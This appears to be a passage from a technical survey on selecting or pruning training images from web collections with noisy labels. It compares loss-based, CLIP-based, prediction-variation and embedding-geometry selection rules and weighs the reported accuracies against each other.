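Only the GLUE gap in the six-hour test is clearly larger than the variation between runs, so RHO-LOSS was slightly worse than ordinary training or about equal to it. Kaddour and colleagues then repeated the 12-hour test without counting the scoring time, which let RHO-LOSS run for about 5.3 times as long. Its loss on unseen text was a little lower than that of ordinary training (2.19 against 2.21), but its GLUE score was still lower (77.2 against 77.8). Scoring time was therefore not the only reason RHO-LOSS brought no gain.

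These results apply only partly to noisy image collections. RHO-LOSS is good at skipping mislabelled examples and ones the model has already learned. BERT's training text has no class labels that a search engine could get wrong. Training also covered less than one full pass through the text, so it repeated few examples. On the small image collections, RHO-LOSS's lead over uniform selection grew by 1 to 3 points when labels were switched.

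The criticism of how researchers measure speed does apply to images. A network usually reaches its best accuracy only after the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to its parameters, has gradually shrunk. Comparing methods before that point, or with a schedule that doesn't suit ordinary training, makes ordinary training look worse than it is. Mindermann and colleagues used an optimiser's default settings without tuning. On half of CIFAR-10, uniform selection reached 87% and RHO-LOSS 91%. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (Cho, Shin and colleagues, 2025) used a shrinking learning rate and a longer run, and reports 93.2% from a random half. On CIFAR-100 it reports 71.7%, where RHO-LOSS had reached 61%. The run lengths differ, so these numbers do not rank the methods, but they do show that the uniform baseline for RHO-LOSS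 was far from the best accuracy that random images can give.

### A pretrained classifier instead of a holdout network

RHO-LOSS needs a holdout set and a new holdout network for every task. Deng, Cui and Zhu (2023), in *Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection*, replace that network with the image-text model CLIP. They use it as a zero-shot classifier, one that needs only the class names and no labelled examples. They also restore some of the averaging over parameters that RHO-LOSS drops. A formula places a bell-shaped distribution around the current parameters of the network's last layer, and the method draws many slightly different versions of the network's output from it. Rearranged, their score is

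(1 − α) × [log p_CLIP − log p_avg] + α × [avg(log p) − log p_avg].

Here p_CLIP is the probability CLIP gives to the image's label, p is the probability one version of the current network gives it, and p_avg and avg(log p) are the averages of p and log p over all versions. Deng and colleagues choose α between 0.1 and 0.4.

The left bracket is the reducible holdout loss with CLIP as the holdout network. The right bracket is a penalty for disagreement between the versions. If two versions both give the label a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, p_avg is still 0.5, but the right bracket falls to −0.51 and the image moves down the ranking.

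Deng and colleagues tested this on the first 100 and first 200 classes of WebVision. They trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters on half of the images, again selecting a tenth of each batch, and measured accuracy on the hand-checked validation images of WebVision and ImageNet.

| Classes | Validation images | Uniform selection | RHO-LOSS | Bayesian selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | WebVision | 27% | 42% | 60% |
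| 100 | ImageNet | 23% | 37% | 55% |
| 200 | WebVision | 26% | 42% | 61% |
| 200 | ImageNet | 19% | 39% | 56% |

With the full training set instead of half, Bayesian selection reached 68% on WebVision's validation images and 64% on ImageNet's with either number of classes.

The leads are very large, and WebVision has the kinds of errors that matter here, including outliers. But the uniform baseline is again suspiciously weak. In the filtering studies described earlier, ordinary training on the first 50 classes of WebVision reached 67% to 79%. Fewer classes make the task easier, but that can hardly explain a gap of 40 points. Deng and colleagues probably trained their networks for too few steps to get far with random images, so the table mostly shows which rule makes networks learn fastest in a short run.

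It is also unclear how much CLIP contributes. On clean CIFAR-100, Deng and colleagues used CLIP in the plain RHO-LOSS formula and reached a final accuracy of 58%, or 60% with a stronger version of CLIP. RHO-LOSS with its own holdout network had reached 61%. Deng and colleagues' full method reached 63% with either CLIP or the RHO-LOSS holdout network, so on that collection the gain came from averaging over versions of the network, and CLIP only removed the need for holdout data. CLIP classifies CIFAR-100's tiny pictures poorly, with an accuracy of 41.6%. It probably does better on WebVision's larger photographs and may matter more there, but Deng and colleagues did not repeat the comparison there.

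CLIP's temperature, the setting that controls how confident its probabilities are, had a considerable effect. This fits the worked example above, in which a less confident holdout network moved a mislabelled picture to the top. An epoch on CIFAR-100 took 14 seconds with uniform selection, 18 with RHO-LOSS and 21 with Bayesian selection. The increase is much smaller than expected from the number of calculations, perhaps because loading and preparing the pictures takes up much of each epoch.

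### Image-text agreement as part of a running score

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal-Guided Dynamic Dataset Pruning for Robust and Efficient Data-Centric Learning*, also combine the training loss with CLIP. They compare CLIP's embedding of each image with CLIP's embedding of the text "A photo of" followed by the class name. Each image's score starts at 1. During training, it falls if the image fits the class name well and rises if the image's loss is high. Easy images end up with low scores, and images with a high loss and a poor fit end up with high scores. The method keeps the images whose scores are near the median.

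On clean ImageNet-1K, training on 60% of the images at a time gave 76.8% accuracy, slightly above the 76.4% from training on all of them. For noisy data, Yang and colleagues show example images from a test with 20% wrong labels and 20% of the images kept, but report no accuracies. A rough calculation suggests that the share kept greatly affects how many mislabelled images remain. Suppose 34% of the labels are wrong, as in WebVision, and all the mislabelled images rank at the top. Keeping the middle 70% removes only 15% from the top, so mislabelled images still make up 19 of every 70 kept, or 27%. Keeping the middle 20% removes the top 40%, which includes all the mislabelled images.

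Yang and colleagues add a small trainable layer to each of CLIP's two encoders, image and text, and fit these layers to the collection they want to prune. This makes CLIP more accurate on clean data, but on a web collection it would also fit the layers to some of the wrong labels that CLIP is supposed to detect.

### Predictions that change from epoch to epoch

Changes in a network's predictions during training can help distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones, without any other model. Early in training, a dog that is hard to recognise and a cat labelled "dog" can have equally high losses. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* reports that, on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class for the hard dogs, while for the mislabelled cats the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog".

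After every epoch, the method records the gap between the probability of the given label and that of each other class. It applies the Mann–Kendall test to each gap, which counts the pairs of epochs in which the later value is higher and subtracts the pairs in which it is lower. For gaps of −0.10, −0.05, −0.06 and 0.02, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so the count is +4. An image passes only if all its gaps show a clear upward trend. When added to small-loss selection or AUM, the test recovers correctly labelled images that those methods rejected. *Beyond Loss Values* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead follows the loss over time and compares it with the average loss on a small reference set assumed to be clean.

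Cho and colleagues use the variation of the predictions to choose images for pruning. Their score, DUAL, takes the probabilities of the given label over ten successive epochs and computes

(1 − mean) × standard deviation.

The final score is the average over all such windows in the early part of training. An easy picture with a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.02 scores 0.0006. A mislabelled picture whose label probability stays near 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, scores about 0.01. A hard picture whose label probability climbs unsteadily around 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, scores 0.12. The difficulty term removes easy pictures, and the variation term removes those whose label the network has not begun to learn.

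Cho and colleagues randomly switched 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100, mislabelling 10,000 images, and kept the half of the images with the highest scores. Only 116 of the 25,000 images they kept were mislabelled, while a random half would have contained about 5,000. The table compares the accuracies of a ResNet-18 after ordinary training without label correction.

| Share kept | DUAL, 20% wrong | Uniform, 20% wrong | DUAL, 40% wrong | Uniform, 40% wrong |
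|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75.4% | 61.8% | 64.7% | 47.0% |
| 50% | 73.4% | 58.1% | 69.9% | 43.2% |
| 30% | 67.6% | 50.1% | 64.2% | 33.6% |
| 10% | 43.3% | 32.0% | 49.6% | 19.5% |

Training on the whole noisy collection gave 65.3% with 20% wrong labels and 52.7% with 40%. The half that DUAL chose from the collection with 20% wrong labels did better than a random half of the clean collection, which gave 71.7%. DUAL's half had almost no wrong labels, and unlike a small-loss subset it did not consist of the easiest images. Dyn-Unc, an older score that uses only the variation, did equally well when choosing half of the same collection, so most of the benefit seems to come from the variation. DUAL's advantage is that it took 50 epochs of training to compute in these tests, compared with 200 for Dyn-Unc.

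All the wrong labels in these tests were switched at random, which is the easiest case for DUAL. A random wrong label usually has nothing to do with the picture, so its probability stays close to zero for many epochs. When a seller describes a hoodie as a windbreaker, the network may well give "windbreaker" a substantial probability that rises and falls during training, which is the pattern DUAL uses to identify hard, correctly labelled images. The test collections also contained no outliers. DUAL's results on random errors are very good, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on WebVision.

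### Errors that the judging model shares

A second model can only expose errors that it does not make itself. For Clothing-1M, Mindermann and colleagues took the holdout images from the noisy collection, so the holdout network learned from the same kinds of wrong labels as the main one. Random errors do little harm because they are hard to predict from other images, but errors that a search query repeats are easy to predict. In the earlier example of loggerhead birds labelled as turtles, the holdout network might give the label "loggerhead turtle" a probability of 0.9, while the main network, early in training, gives it 0.3. The birds' reducible holdout loss is then 1.20 − 0.11, or about 1.1, twice that of the hard picture in the worked example, so RHO-LOSS would select the birds first.

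A holdout set with hand-checked labels would solve this, but holding out 10% of Clothing-1M would mean checking about 100,000 images, more than most people can manage. Mindermann and colleagues suggest deliberately choosing an unbiased holdout set, because its contents determine which images RHO-LOSS scores highly. If a class is rare in the holdout set, the holdout network learns it badly and its images get low scores. In their CIFAR-100 test with 80 rare classes, RHO-LOSS chose images from those classes somewhat less often than uniform selection did. WebVision's classes differ greatly in size, so the same could happen to its smallest ones.

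CLIP should be better at catching errors that follow a pattern, because it never trained on the collection's labels. But it needs unambiguous class names, and it performs poorly on some subjects. Yang and colleagues give medical images and scientific diagrams as examples, and Deng and colleagues warn that their method may fail when the zero-shot classifier does. If a picture of an unusual species is correctly labelled, but CLIP gives that label a probability of 0.02 and the main network gives it 0.1, the picture's score in the RHO-LOSS formula is 2.30 − 3.91 = −1.61, far below an outlier's. This kind of rule would tend to pick too few images from the classes CLIP recognises poorly, which are the classes where a new training set is most useful.

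Using a pretrained model also makes it hard to tell what selection achieves. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) points out that a filter built on CLIP passes on some of CLIP's knowledge to the new model, and that researchers often cannot inspect the data used to train the pretrained model. It instead trains a CLIP model and filters the data with it at the same time. Another way to check what selection adds is to compare it with simply using CLIP. On clean CIFAR-100, Deng and colleagues got 58.5% with a simple classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings with uniform selection, against 63.3% for their method. They do not report this comparison for WebVision.

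The images that people checked to estimate the noise rate can reveal these weaknesses before training starts. For each class, one can count how many of the correctly labelled images the judging model assigns to another class. The model's predictions for the unchecked images are useful if it gets only a few of these wrong, but if it gets most of them wrong, as CLIP might for a group of similar beetles, picking images from that class at random is safer than using the model to select them.

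## Covering the variety of the data without being drawn to outliers

Small-loss selection and most rules for separating hard images from mislabelled ones depend on what a network predicts for each image. Other rules use the image's position in embedding space and are meant to select every kind of picture in the collection with few near-repeats. This could avoid small-loss selection's tendency to keep only easy images. But in a web collection, the images farthest from the rest are often outliers, such as the map filed under "tree frog".

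### Four rules and what they assume about distant images

k-centre selection treats a distant image as ground that the subset has yet to cover. It looks for the subset *S* of a fixed size that minimises

maxᵢ min_{j∈S} *d*ᵢⱼ,

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the embeddings of images *i* and *j*. CRUST, the method that picks central images by their gradients, adds up such distances. k-centre looks only at the largest one, so a single image far from all the others can decide the choice. In practice, people approximate the best subset by starting with one image and repeatedly adding the image farthest from those already chosen.

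Sener and Savarese, who brought k-centre selection to deep networks, proved that reducing the largest distance between an image and its nearest selected image gives a tighter limit on the loss over the whole collection. According to Zheng and colleagues, the proof assumes that the network fits the subset perfectly and that the loss and the class probabilities change smoothly with position. However, the proof concerns the loss on the collection's own labels, and fitting those labels well is not the goal if a third of them are wrong.

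*Moderate Coreset* (2023) assumes that the images nearest to and farthest from their class centre are not useful. For each class, it averages the embeddings to find the centre, measures every image's distance from it, and keeps the images closest to the median distance. It argues that rules with a fixed preference, such as for the hardest images, fail when conditions change because the best range of scores changes too.

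Self-supervised prototype selection, from Sorscher and colleagues, does not use the labels. It trains a network on the images, clusters the embeddings, and measures each image's distance to the nearest cluster centre, its prototype. Images far from every prototype count as hard, and the method keeps those when data are plentiful.

Coverage-centric selection (CCS), from Zheng and colleagues, spreads the subset across difficulty scores instead of positions in embedding space. It first discards a share of the hardest images, on the assumption that these are often mislabelled or too unusual to be worth including in a small subset. It then divides the range of remaining scores into 50 bands of equal width and selects the same number of images from each, making up any shortfall in sparse bands from the others. The resulting subsets cover embedding space better than subsets of the same size chosen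 hardest-first.

Both steps are necessary. With 10% of clean CIFAR-10 kept, the two together reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for uniform selection. The bands alone reached 59.4%, and keeping only the easiest images did barely better than uniform selection. CCS also beat uniform selection by about 5 points on ImageNet-1K, again with 10% kept. With many wrong labels, however, the upper bands would consist mostly of mislabelled images. Unless the first step removed these, an equal budget per band would select more of them than uniform selection does.

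### How outliers move a class centre

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers and the images of a class lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their mean and median are both 3. Two outliers at 100 move the mean to about 31, far from every image, but move the median only to 4.

k-centre selection suffers most. In the variant that Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, tested, it starts with the image nearest the class mean, here the one at 5. It then picks an outlier at 100, and then the image at 1. If the outliers lay at 100 and −100 instead, they would be its second and third picks. Web outliers are probably more like this, since a map, a book cover and a plastic toy have little in common. *Complement Submodular Information Measures for Balanced and Robust Data Selection* (2026) makes the same point about badly corrupted images, which look very diverse because they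 are isolated.

Even on ImageNet-1K, which has few outliers, Liu and Han found that k-centre's picks shifted towards images far from the centre of their class. In mini-WebVision, an average class has about 1,320 images, about 320 of them outliers. Keeping 20% means selecting 264 images per class, so in principle all of them could be outliers.

Moderate selection works better in the small example. Without the outliers, the median distance from the mean is 1, and the rule selects the images at 2 and 4 first. With them, the median distance is about 29, and the rule selects the image at 2 first, followed by those at 1 and 3. It still avoids the outliers, but it now takes images from one side of the class, because the outliers have shifted the mean so far that the image at 5 is closest to it. The rule also excludes fewer outliers as the share of images kept grows. Keeping the middle 80% drops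 only about the farthest 10%, which would leave more than half of mini-WebVision's outliers in the subset.

Prototypes are averages too, so outliers can shift them. An outlier that appears many times, such as a placeholder for a missing picture, could get its own prototype.

### Results with human labelling errors

Park and colleagues tested three of the rules on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. The table shows results with 20% of the images kept and SOP+ as the re-labelling method.

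| Rule | Wrong labels, CIFAR-10N (18%) | Accuracy | Wrong labels, CIFAR-10N (40%) | Accuracy | Wrong labels, CIFAR-100N | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-centre | 19.0% | 86.3% | 40.0% | 81.9% | 37.5% | 44.8% |
| Moderate | 6.6% | 87.8% | 31.7% | 75.2% | 33.2% | 46.4% |
| Prototypes | 25.2% | 80.5% | 48.5% | 70.8% | 52.7% | 39.2% |
| Uniform selection | about 18% | 87.5% | about 40% | 81.9% | about 40% | 46.5% |

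None of the three clearly beat uniform selection. When 80% of the data was kept, each matched it or beat it by less than a point. With DivideMix on CIFAR-100N, k-centre was 7.5 points ahead of uniform selection when 20% was kept and 5.3 points behind when 40% was kept, so the comparison also depends on the training method.

k-centre's subsets are about as noisy as the collections. This makes sense if the rule ran over the whole collection at once, because a wrong label then has little effect on where a picture lies. It also means that these results cannot reveal k-centre's main weakness, since the CIFAR sets contain no outliers.

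In the milder version of CIFAR-10N, the Moderate rule removed most of the wrong labels but did not measurably improve accuracy. In the noisier version, its subset was again cleaner than a random one, but accuracy was 7 points lower. This may be because the rule skips the images nearest the class centre, which are the most likely to be correctly labelled, and a re-labelling method needs such images to correct the others. The noise shares reported for larger subsets of CIFAR-100N are not reliable. An 80% subset is reported to have 64.6% wrong labels, or about 25,800, but the whole collection has only about 20,000.

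Park and colleagues describe their prototype rule as choosing the most typical images. But its subsets were noisier than random ones, and this result fits the original rule, which keeps images far from the prototypes, much better than it fits their description.

k-centre is also slow. Park and colleagues could not run it on mini-WebVision, where comparing every pair among 66,000 images involves about 4.4 billion ordered pairs. Liu and Han ran it on all of ImageNet-1K by treating each class separately. In mini-WebVision that would cut the number of pairs about fiftyfold, but it brings the labels back in. A bullfrog labelled "tree frog" is an ordinary picture in the whole collection and an isolated one among the tree frogs, so a class-by-class search is likely to pick it early.

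### Matching a median instead of a mean

Since outliers disturb the mean so easily, one remedy is to replace it. Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data*, do this with the geometric median, the point *z* that minimises the sum of distances to all embeddings:

Σᵢ ‖*z* − φ(*x*ᵢ)‖,

where φ(*x*ᵢ) is the embedding of image *x*ᵢ. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a point ten times as far away counts a hundred times as much. For numbers on a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. If the two outliers move from 100 to a million, the mean jumps to about 286,000 and the median stays at 4. For longer lists of numbers no general formula exists, so Acharya and colleagues start from a guess and repeatedly take a weighted average in which an image twice as far from the current guess gets half the weight.

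The method then builds a subset whose mean is close to this median μ. It keeps a running direction θ, which can start at μ, and repeats two steps:

1. Add the image whose embedding has the largest inner product with θ, the sum of the products of their entries.
2. Replace θ with θ + μ − φ(*x*), where *x* is the image just added.

Suppose μ is (0.6, 0.5), and the candidates include a frog in water at (1, 0), a frog in a tree at (0, 1) and a map at (−1, 0). Their inner products with μ are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.6, so the frog in water is picked first. The direction θ then becomes (0.2, 1.0), the scores change to 0.2, 1.0 and −0.2, and the frog in the tree is picked next. After each pick, θ points towards whatever the subset lacks, which produces variety, while the map still has the lowest score. An older method called herding works the same way but uses the mean as its target.

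Acharya and colleagues prove that the subset's mean approaches the geometric median at a rate of 1/*k* as the subset size *k* grows. The error of a random sample shrinks only as 1/√*k*, and a random sample of a contaminated collection approaches the wrong mean. They also prove that the median stays within a limited distance of the clean images' mean, as long as fewer than half the images are corrupted, no matter how. If ψ is the corrupted share and σ the typical (root-mean-square) distance of clean images from their own mean, the limit is about

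√8 × σ × (1 − ψ)/(1 − 2ψ).

In the example with seven numbers, the limit is 6.7, whereas the median moved by only 1. At WebVision's noise rate of 34%, the limit is 5.8 times the typical distance σ, so the damage is bounded but can still be large. The theorem does not hold for a class like "lighter", where 88% of the checked labels were wrong.

Matching the mean also doesn't guarantee variety. For example, {1, 5} and {2, 4} both have mean 3, but the first pair is more spread out. The proof avoids this problem by assuming an embedding in which different collections always have different means. The embeddings from image networks, which are lists of a few hundred numbers, don't have that property, so the support for the method comes mostly from its experiments.

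In one of these, Acharya and colleagues drew 1,000 points, up to 45% of them from a second cloud far from the first, and selected 100. Uniform selection, herding and the Moderate rule took points from both clouds, while geometric median matching filtered out most of the second. They also trained a ResNet-50 on image collections with randomly switched labels and used the same type of network to compute the embeddings. The next table gives accuracies on CIFAR-100.

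| Rule | 20% wrong, 20% kept | 20% wrong, 30% kept | 35% wrong, 20% kept | 35% wrong, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median matching | 52.6% | 61.0% | 43.3% | 58.4% |
| Herding | 42.3% | 50.5% | 29.4% | 37.5% |
| Moderate | 40.3% | 48.5% | 28.5% | 36.6% |
| Forgetting | 36.5% | 45.8% | 29.5% | 38.0% |
| Uniform selection | 34.5% | 43.3% | 24.5% | 32.3% |

The lead over the best rival is 10 to 20 points. With 20% of labels wrong and 30% of the data kept, the gain over uniform selection is 18 points, the same as Cho and colleagues' DUAL score achieved in that setting with a different network. So selecting by either position or fluctuating predictions can deal with random errors. Acharya and colleagues explain their result by the fact that a randomly mislabelled picture lies far from its assigned class, which assumes that each class has its own median. Herding, which relies on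 the supposedly fragile mean, also beat uniform selection by 5 to 8 points. That suggests wrong labels shift a class mean much less than the outliers at 100 do in the example.

When the labels were right but 20% of the pictures were blurred, fogged, partly covered or otherwise damaged, the method's lead over the Moderate rule fell to between 1 and 4 points. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) points out that such damage is a problem for every rule based on position, because it distorts the distances. None of these image experiments used web labels or pictures from outside the class list. The method also didn't beat training on everything. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, it reached 41.9% with 20% wrong labels and 80% of the images kept, against 44.4% for the whole noisy collection.

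### One sphere per class

Geometric median matching still requires someone to choose what share of the images to keep. *HyperCore* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) determines that share from the data. It trains a small network for each class to place that class's images near the origin and all other images far from it. If *a* is an image's distance from the origin and *h* = √(*a*² + 1) − 1, the loss is *h* for an image with the class's label and −ln(1 − e^(−*h*)) for any other. At distance 0.5, the loss is 0.12 for an image with the class's label and 2.2 for any other. At distance 3, these values are practically reversed.

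The method then draws a sphere around the origin and keeps the class's images inside it. It chooses the radius with the highest Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, which here is the share of the class's images inside the sphere minus the share of all other images inside it. A sphere containing 80% of the images labelled "tree frog" and 5% of the others scores 0.75. A larger one containing 90% and 20% scores 0.70, so the method chooses the smaller sphere. Each class gets its own radius, which suits collections whose noise rate varies between classes.

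Moser and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with randomly switched labels.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, HyperCore | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 90.8% | 94.8% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 29.4% |
| 30% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 41.2% |
| 40% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 50.5% |

The method removes more images as the share of wrong labels grows, without being told that share, and accuracy improves by 3 to 6 points. But it always removes too many. At 20% wrong labels, it discards at least 4,700 correctly labelled images, or 9.4% of the collection, even if it catches every error.

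Moser and colleagues also compared methods at fixed shares of the images, with 10% of the labels switched. Keeping 20% of the images, HyperCore reached 84.2% accuracy, forgetting 83.2% and k-centre 62.0%. K-centre had scored 87.3% on clean labels, and this 25-point drop is far larger than the results on CIFAR-10N would suggest. Part of the difference may come from the use of ordinary training, which can't correct labels. If k-centre also ran class by class here, it would have favoured the mislabelled images. Herding dropped sharply too, to 26.0%, but this result may be unreliable because Liu and Han found an inverted sign in the herding code of DeepCore, a widely used library whose training set-up Moser and colleagues followed.

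The comparison under label noise has no uniform baseline, which is a serious gap because uniform selection beat HyperCore on clean labels at every share kept from 5% to 90% (87.1% to 83.5% at 20%, for example). A sphere favours central images, so when few images are kept it has the same weakness as small-loss selection.

Applying HyperCore to a web collection raises other problems. It took about four minutes per class on CIFAR-10. At that rate, 1,000 classes of the same size would take 67 hours on one machine, though the classes can run in parallel. Moser and colleagues warn that very small classes may get poor boundaries. J also gives equal weight to losing a good image and admitting a bad one, and a class may need a different balance. HyperCore may be able to reject some outliers. Maps turn up under many animal names, so the "tree frog" network would see maps with other labels and learn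 to exclude them. It would have no such examples for a kind of outlier that occurs only under "tree frog".

### Rare images that look like outliers

Most tree frogs are green, so a blue one may lie as far from the class centre as a mislabelled map. Suppose 40 of the 1,320 images in a mini-WebVision class show unusual but valid frogs, and these are mixed with about 320 outliers among the 360 images farthest from the centre. Dropping those 360 images loses all the unusual frogs, while keeping them means accepting eight outliers for each unusual frog. Distance from the centre cannot separate the two groups, whether the centre is a mean or a median.

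Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, use a different clue, which is whether an unusual image has company. They pass embeddings through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a long list of mostly zeros, in which each remaining number often stands for a recognisable pattern such as a colour or a background. They call these patterns concepts and choose the subset that maximises

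Σ_c ln(1 + total strength of concept *c* in the subset).

If the subset already has a total of 9 for "green skin", another image of strength 1 adds ln(11/10), or 0.10, while the first image with "blue skin" adds ln 2, or 0.69. To avoid favouring every outlier, the method also gives an image credit for the concepts of the images that have it among their nearest neighbours. Blue frogs earn this credit because they are neighbours of other blue frogs, but a lone map earns none. The map still adds 0.69 for its own new concept, about seven times as much as another green frog, so the extra credit makes isolated images less likely to be selected without excluding them.

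Zhang and colleagues compared the method with the other rules on NABirds, a collection of bird species, and on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. The Waterbirds score is the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately. They also trained CLIP models on parts of CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web pictures, and tested how well the models classified ImageNet-1K images without further training.

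| Rule | NABirds, 10% kept | Waterbirds, 10% kept | CC12M, 10% kept | CC12M, 70% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Tail* | 42.9% | 68.6% | 6.4% | 30.9% |
| CCS | 39.7% | 52.8% | 4.0% | 25.2% |
| Moderate | 34.6% | 60.5% | 3.8% | 29.0% |
| k-centre | 31.6% | 57.5% | 1.7% | 29.3% |
| Uniform selection | 35.6% | 52.3% | 3.6% | 26.4% |

The gains are largest for small subsets. On CC12M, the only web collection here, k-centre did half as well as uniform selection when keeping 10% of the data, but better when keeping 70%. Outliers would produce this pattern, because k-centre picks them first and a large subset dilutes them. But CC12M has captions instead of class labels, so these results are weak evidence about label swaps. The concepts come from the picture alone, so a wrong label does not affect whether the rule picks an image. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data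 Selection* (2026) reports that selection by similar features stayed stable on CIFAR-100 with 20% injected errors, while rules based on the loss kept selecting the same mislabelled images.

Checking for neighbours also has a weakness on web data. If a search returns the same advertisement twenty times, each copy has many close neighbours, so the advertisement would look like a rare but genuine kind of picture. Removing near-duplicates first would help with exact repeats.

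Other methods also use the labels. TopoFilter, as Sun and colleagues describe it, links similar images within each class, keeps the largest connected group and drops isolated images. It would therefore drop the blue frogs unless a chain of similar images connected them to the green ones. Sun and colleagues consider embeddings too imperfect to be the only basis for selection. Their own method also considers an image's nearest neighbours, so a blue frog that the network misjudges can still be kept. It classifies each rejected image as an outlier or a label swap, depending on how much the predictions for two altered copies differ.

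It also trains on the three groups differently. Accepted images are used normally. For a suspected swap, a slowly updated copy of the network generates several possible labels, and training narrows them down. For a suspected outlier, the network learns only which classes the picture does not show. This is safer than giving a doubtful image a definite label, since "not a car wheel" is true of both a map and a blue frog. Someone who needs a small subset can't keep every doubtful image, but can still use the grouping to decide which distant images to include.

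The labels of an image's neighbours can also help distinguish mislabelled images from unusual ones. A map lies close to other maps, which are labelled with the names of many different animals, while the neighbours of a blue tree frog should mostly be labelled "tree frog". Checking a few distant images from each class would show whether this holds in a given collection. The method would fail for outliers that come from a single ambiguous query, such as the birds among the loggerhead turtles, because their neighbours all have the same wrong label.

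## How many images to keep, and from which classes

Whatever rule you use to rank the images, you still have to decide how many to keep and how to divide them among the classes. In WebVision, the largest classes have more than 30 times as many images as the smallest, and noise rates range from under 1% to 88% across classes. A single cut-off for the whole collection can therefore drastically change the balance between classes.

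### Quantity against quality on WebVision

In 2017, Li and colleagues tested whether a large number of web images can make up for wrong labels. They drew sets of 128,000, 320,000, 640,000 and 1.28 million images from WebVision and sets of the same sizes from ImageNet-1K, with the same number of images per class in both. Where a WebVision class was too small, they duplicated some of its images. They then trained AlexNet on each set and measured its accuracy on WebVision's hand-checked validation images.

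With 1.28 million training images from each source, the network reached 55.11% accuracy when trained on WebVision and 52.58% when trained on ImageNet-1K. The lead shrank as the training sets got smaller, and with 128,000 images WebVision fell behind. This test favours WebVision because the validation images came from the same searches as its training images. On a neutral test, WebVision would probably have fallen behind at a larger training set size.

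The experiment also suggests that class balance matters. In a separate run, Li and colleagues kept half of every WebVision class, so large classes stayed large. Training on these 1.22 million images gave 52.22% accuracy, almost 3 points less than training on the 1.28 million images with ImageNet's much more even class sizes. Both sets came from the same collection and differed in size by only 5%, so most of the gap is probably due to balance. Training on all 2.4 million images gave 57.03%, only about 2 points more than the even set, which was about half the size.

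### Why wrong labels cost more in a small subset

A set of 128,000 images has about 128 per class. At WebVision's average noise rate, about 84 of those have correct labels, but in a class like "lighter" only about 15 do. In the set of 1.28 million, even "lighter" would have about 150 correctly labeled images.

One way to put this in numbers is to ask how many clean examples a noisy set is worth. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, use a classical result for two classes. If a share η of the labels is flipped at random, *D* examples are worth about

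*D* × (1 − 2η)²

clean ones. The same factor underlies the bound that Shubham and colleagues used to compare clean subsets with noisy collections. It does not depend on *D*, so noise destroys the same proportion of a small set as of a large one. But losing that proportion hurts a small set more, because accuracy rises steeply with the first images and slowly with later ones.

Suppose a network trained on 128,000 clean images has an error 20 percentage points above the lowest it could reach, and this excess shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images. Ten times as many images then reduce the excess to 6.3 points. If 18% of the labels are wrong, each image is worth 0.41 of a clean one, which makes the excess 1.56 times as large at either size. The wrong labels therefore raise the excess by 11 points in the small set, from 20 to 31.3, and by less than 4 in the large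 one, from 6.3 to 9.9.

However, the formula greatly underestimates the value of WebVision's images. At a noise rate of 34%, it treats 1.28 million web images as equivalent to about 131,000 clean ones, yet training on them gave better results on WebVision's validation set than training on 1.28 million ImageNet images. With two classes, every flipped label supports the same wrong answer, whereas with 1,000 classes the errors can scatter and partly cancel. Subramanyam and colleagues also found milder damage when they injected noise into the training text of language models. The effective amount of data fell by a smaller proportion than its quality did. Because this evidence comes from text, it supports the general pattern better than any particular number for images.

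Wrong labels are also harder to find in small sets. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, trained networks on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of a CIFAR-10 set with 40% random label errors. Networks trained on more images had a wider gap between their losses on correct and wrong labels, and the subsets selected with them were purer. So it makes sense to compute scores with a network trained on the whole collection, even when the final subset will be small.

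### One cut-off for every class

Suppose two classes have 1,000 images each, with 12% of the labels correct in one, as in "lighter", and 99% in the other, much as in "tractor". A perfect filter would keep 120 images of the first class and 990 of the second, a ratio of about one to eight.

A real filter does worse, because the network has trained on few correct examples of the noisy class and predicts their labels with less confidence. Suppose a loss cut-off keeps 95% of the correctly labelled images in the clean class but only half of those in the noisy class, along with 5% of the mislabelled images in each. It keeps 941 images of the clean class and 104 of the noisy one, and 44 of those 104 are mislabelled. A rule that keeps the images with the highest losses fills the subset with images from the noisy class, nearly all of them mislabelled.

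Losses are not comparable between classes. Gui and colleagues proved that correctly labelled images have a lower loss than mislabelled ones *with the same label*, provided that the network is close to ideal, each class keeps its own label more often than it receives any other, and no other class receives that label at a higher rate. An ideal network gives each label a probability equal to how often it occurs on that kind of picture. If 40% of cats are labelled "dog", a cat labelled "dog" has a loss of −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If only 35% of the pictures in another class keep their correct label and the rest are spread over many labels, a correctly labelled picture of that class has a loss of −ln 0.35, or 1.05. A shared cut-off at 1.0 would keep the mislabelled cat and drop the correctly labelled picture.

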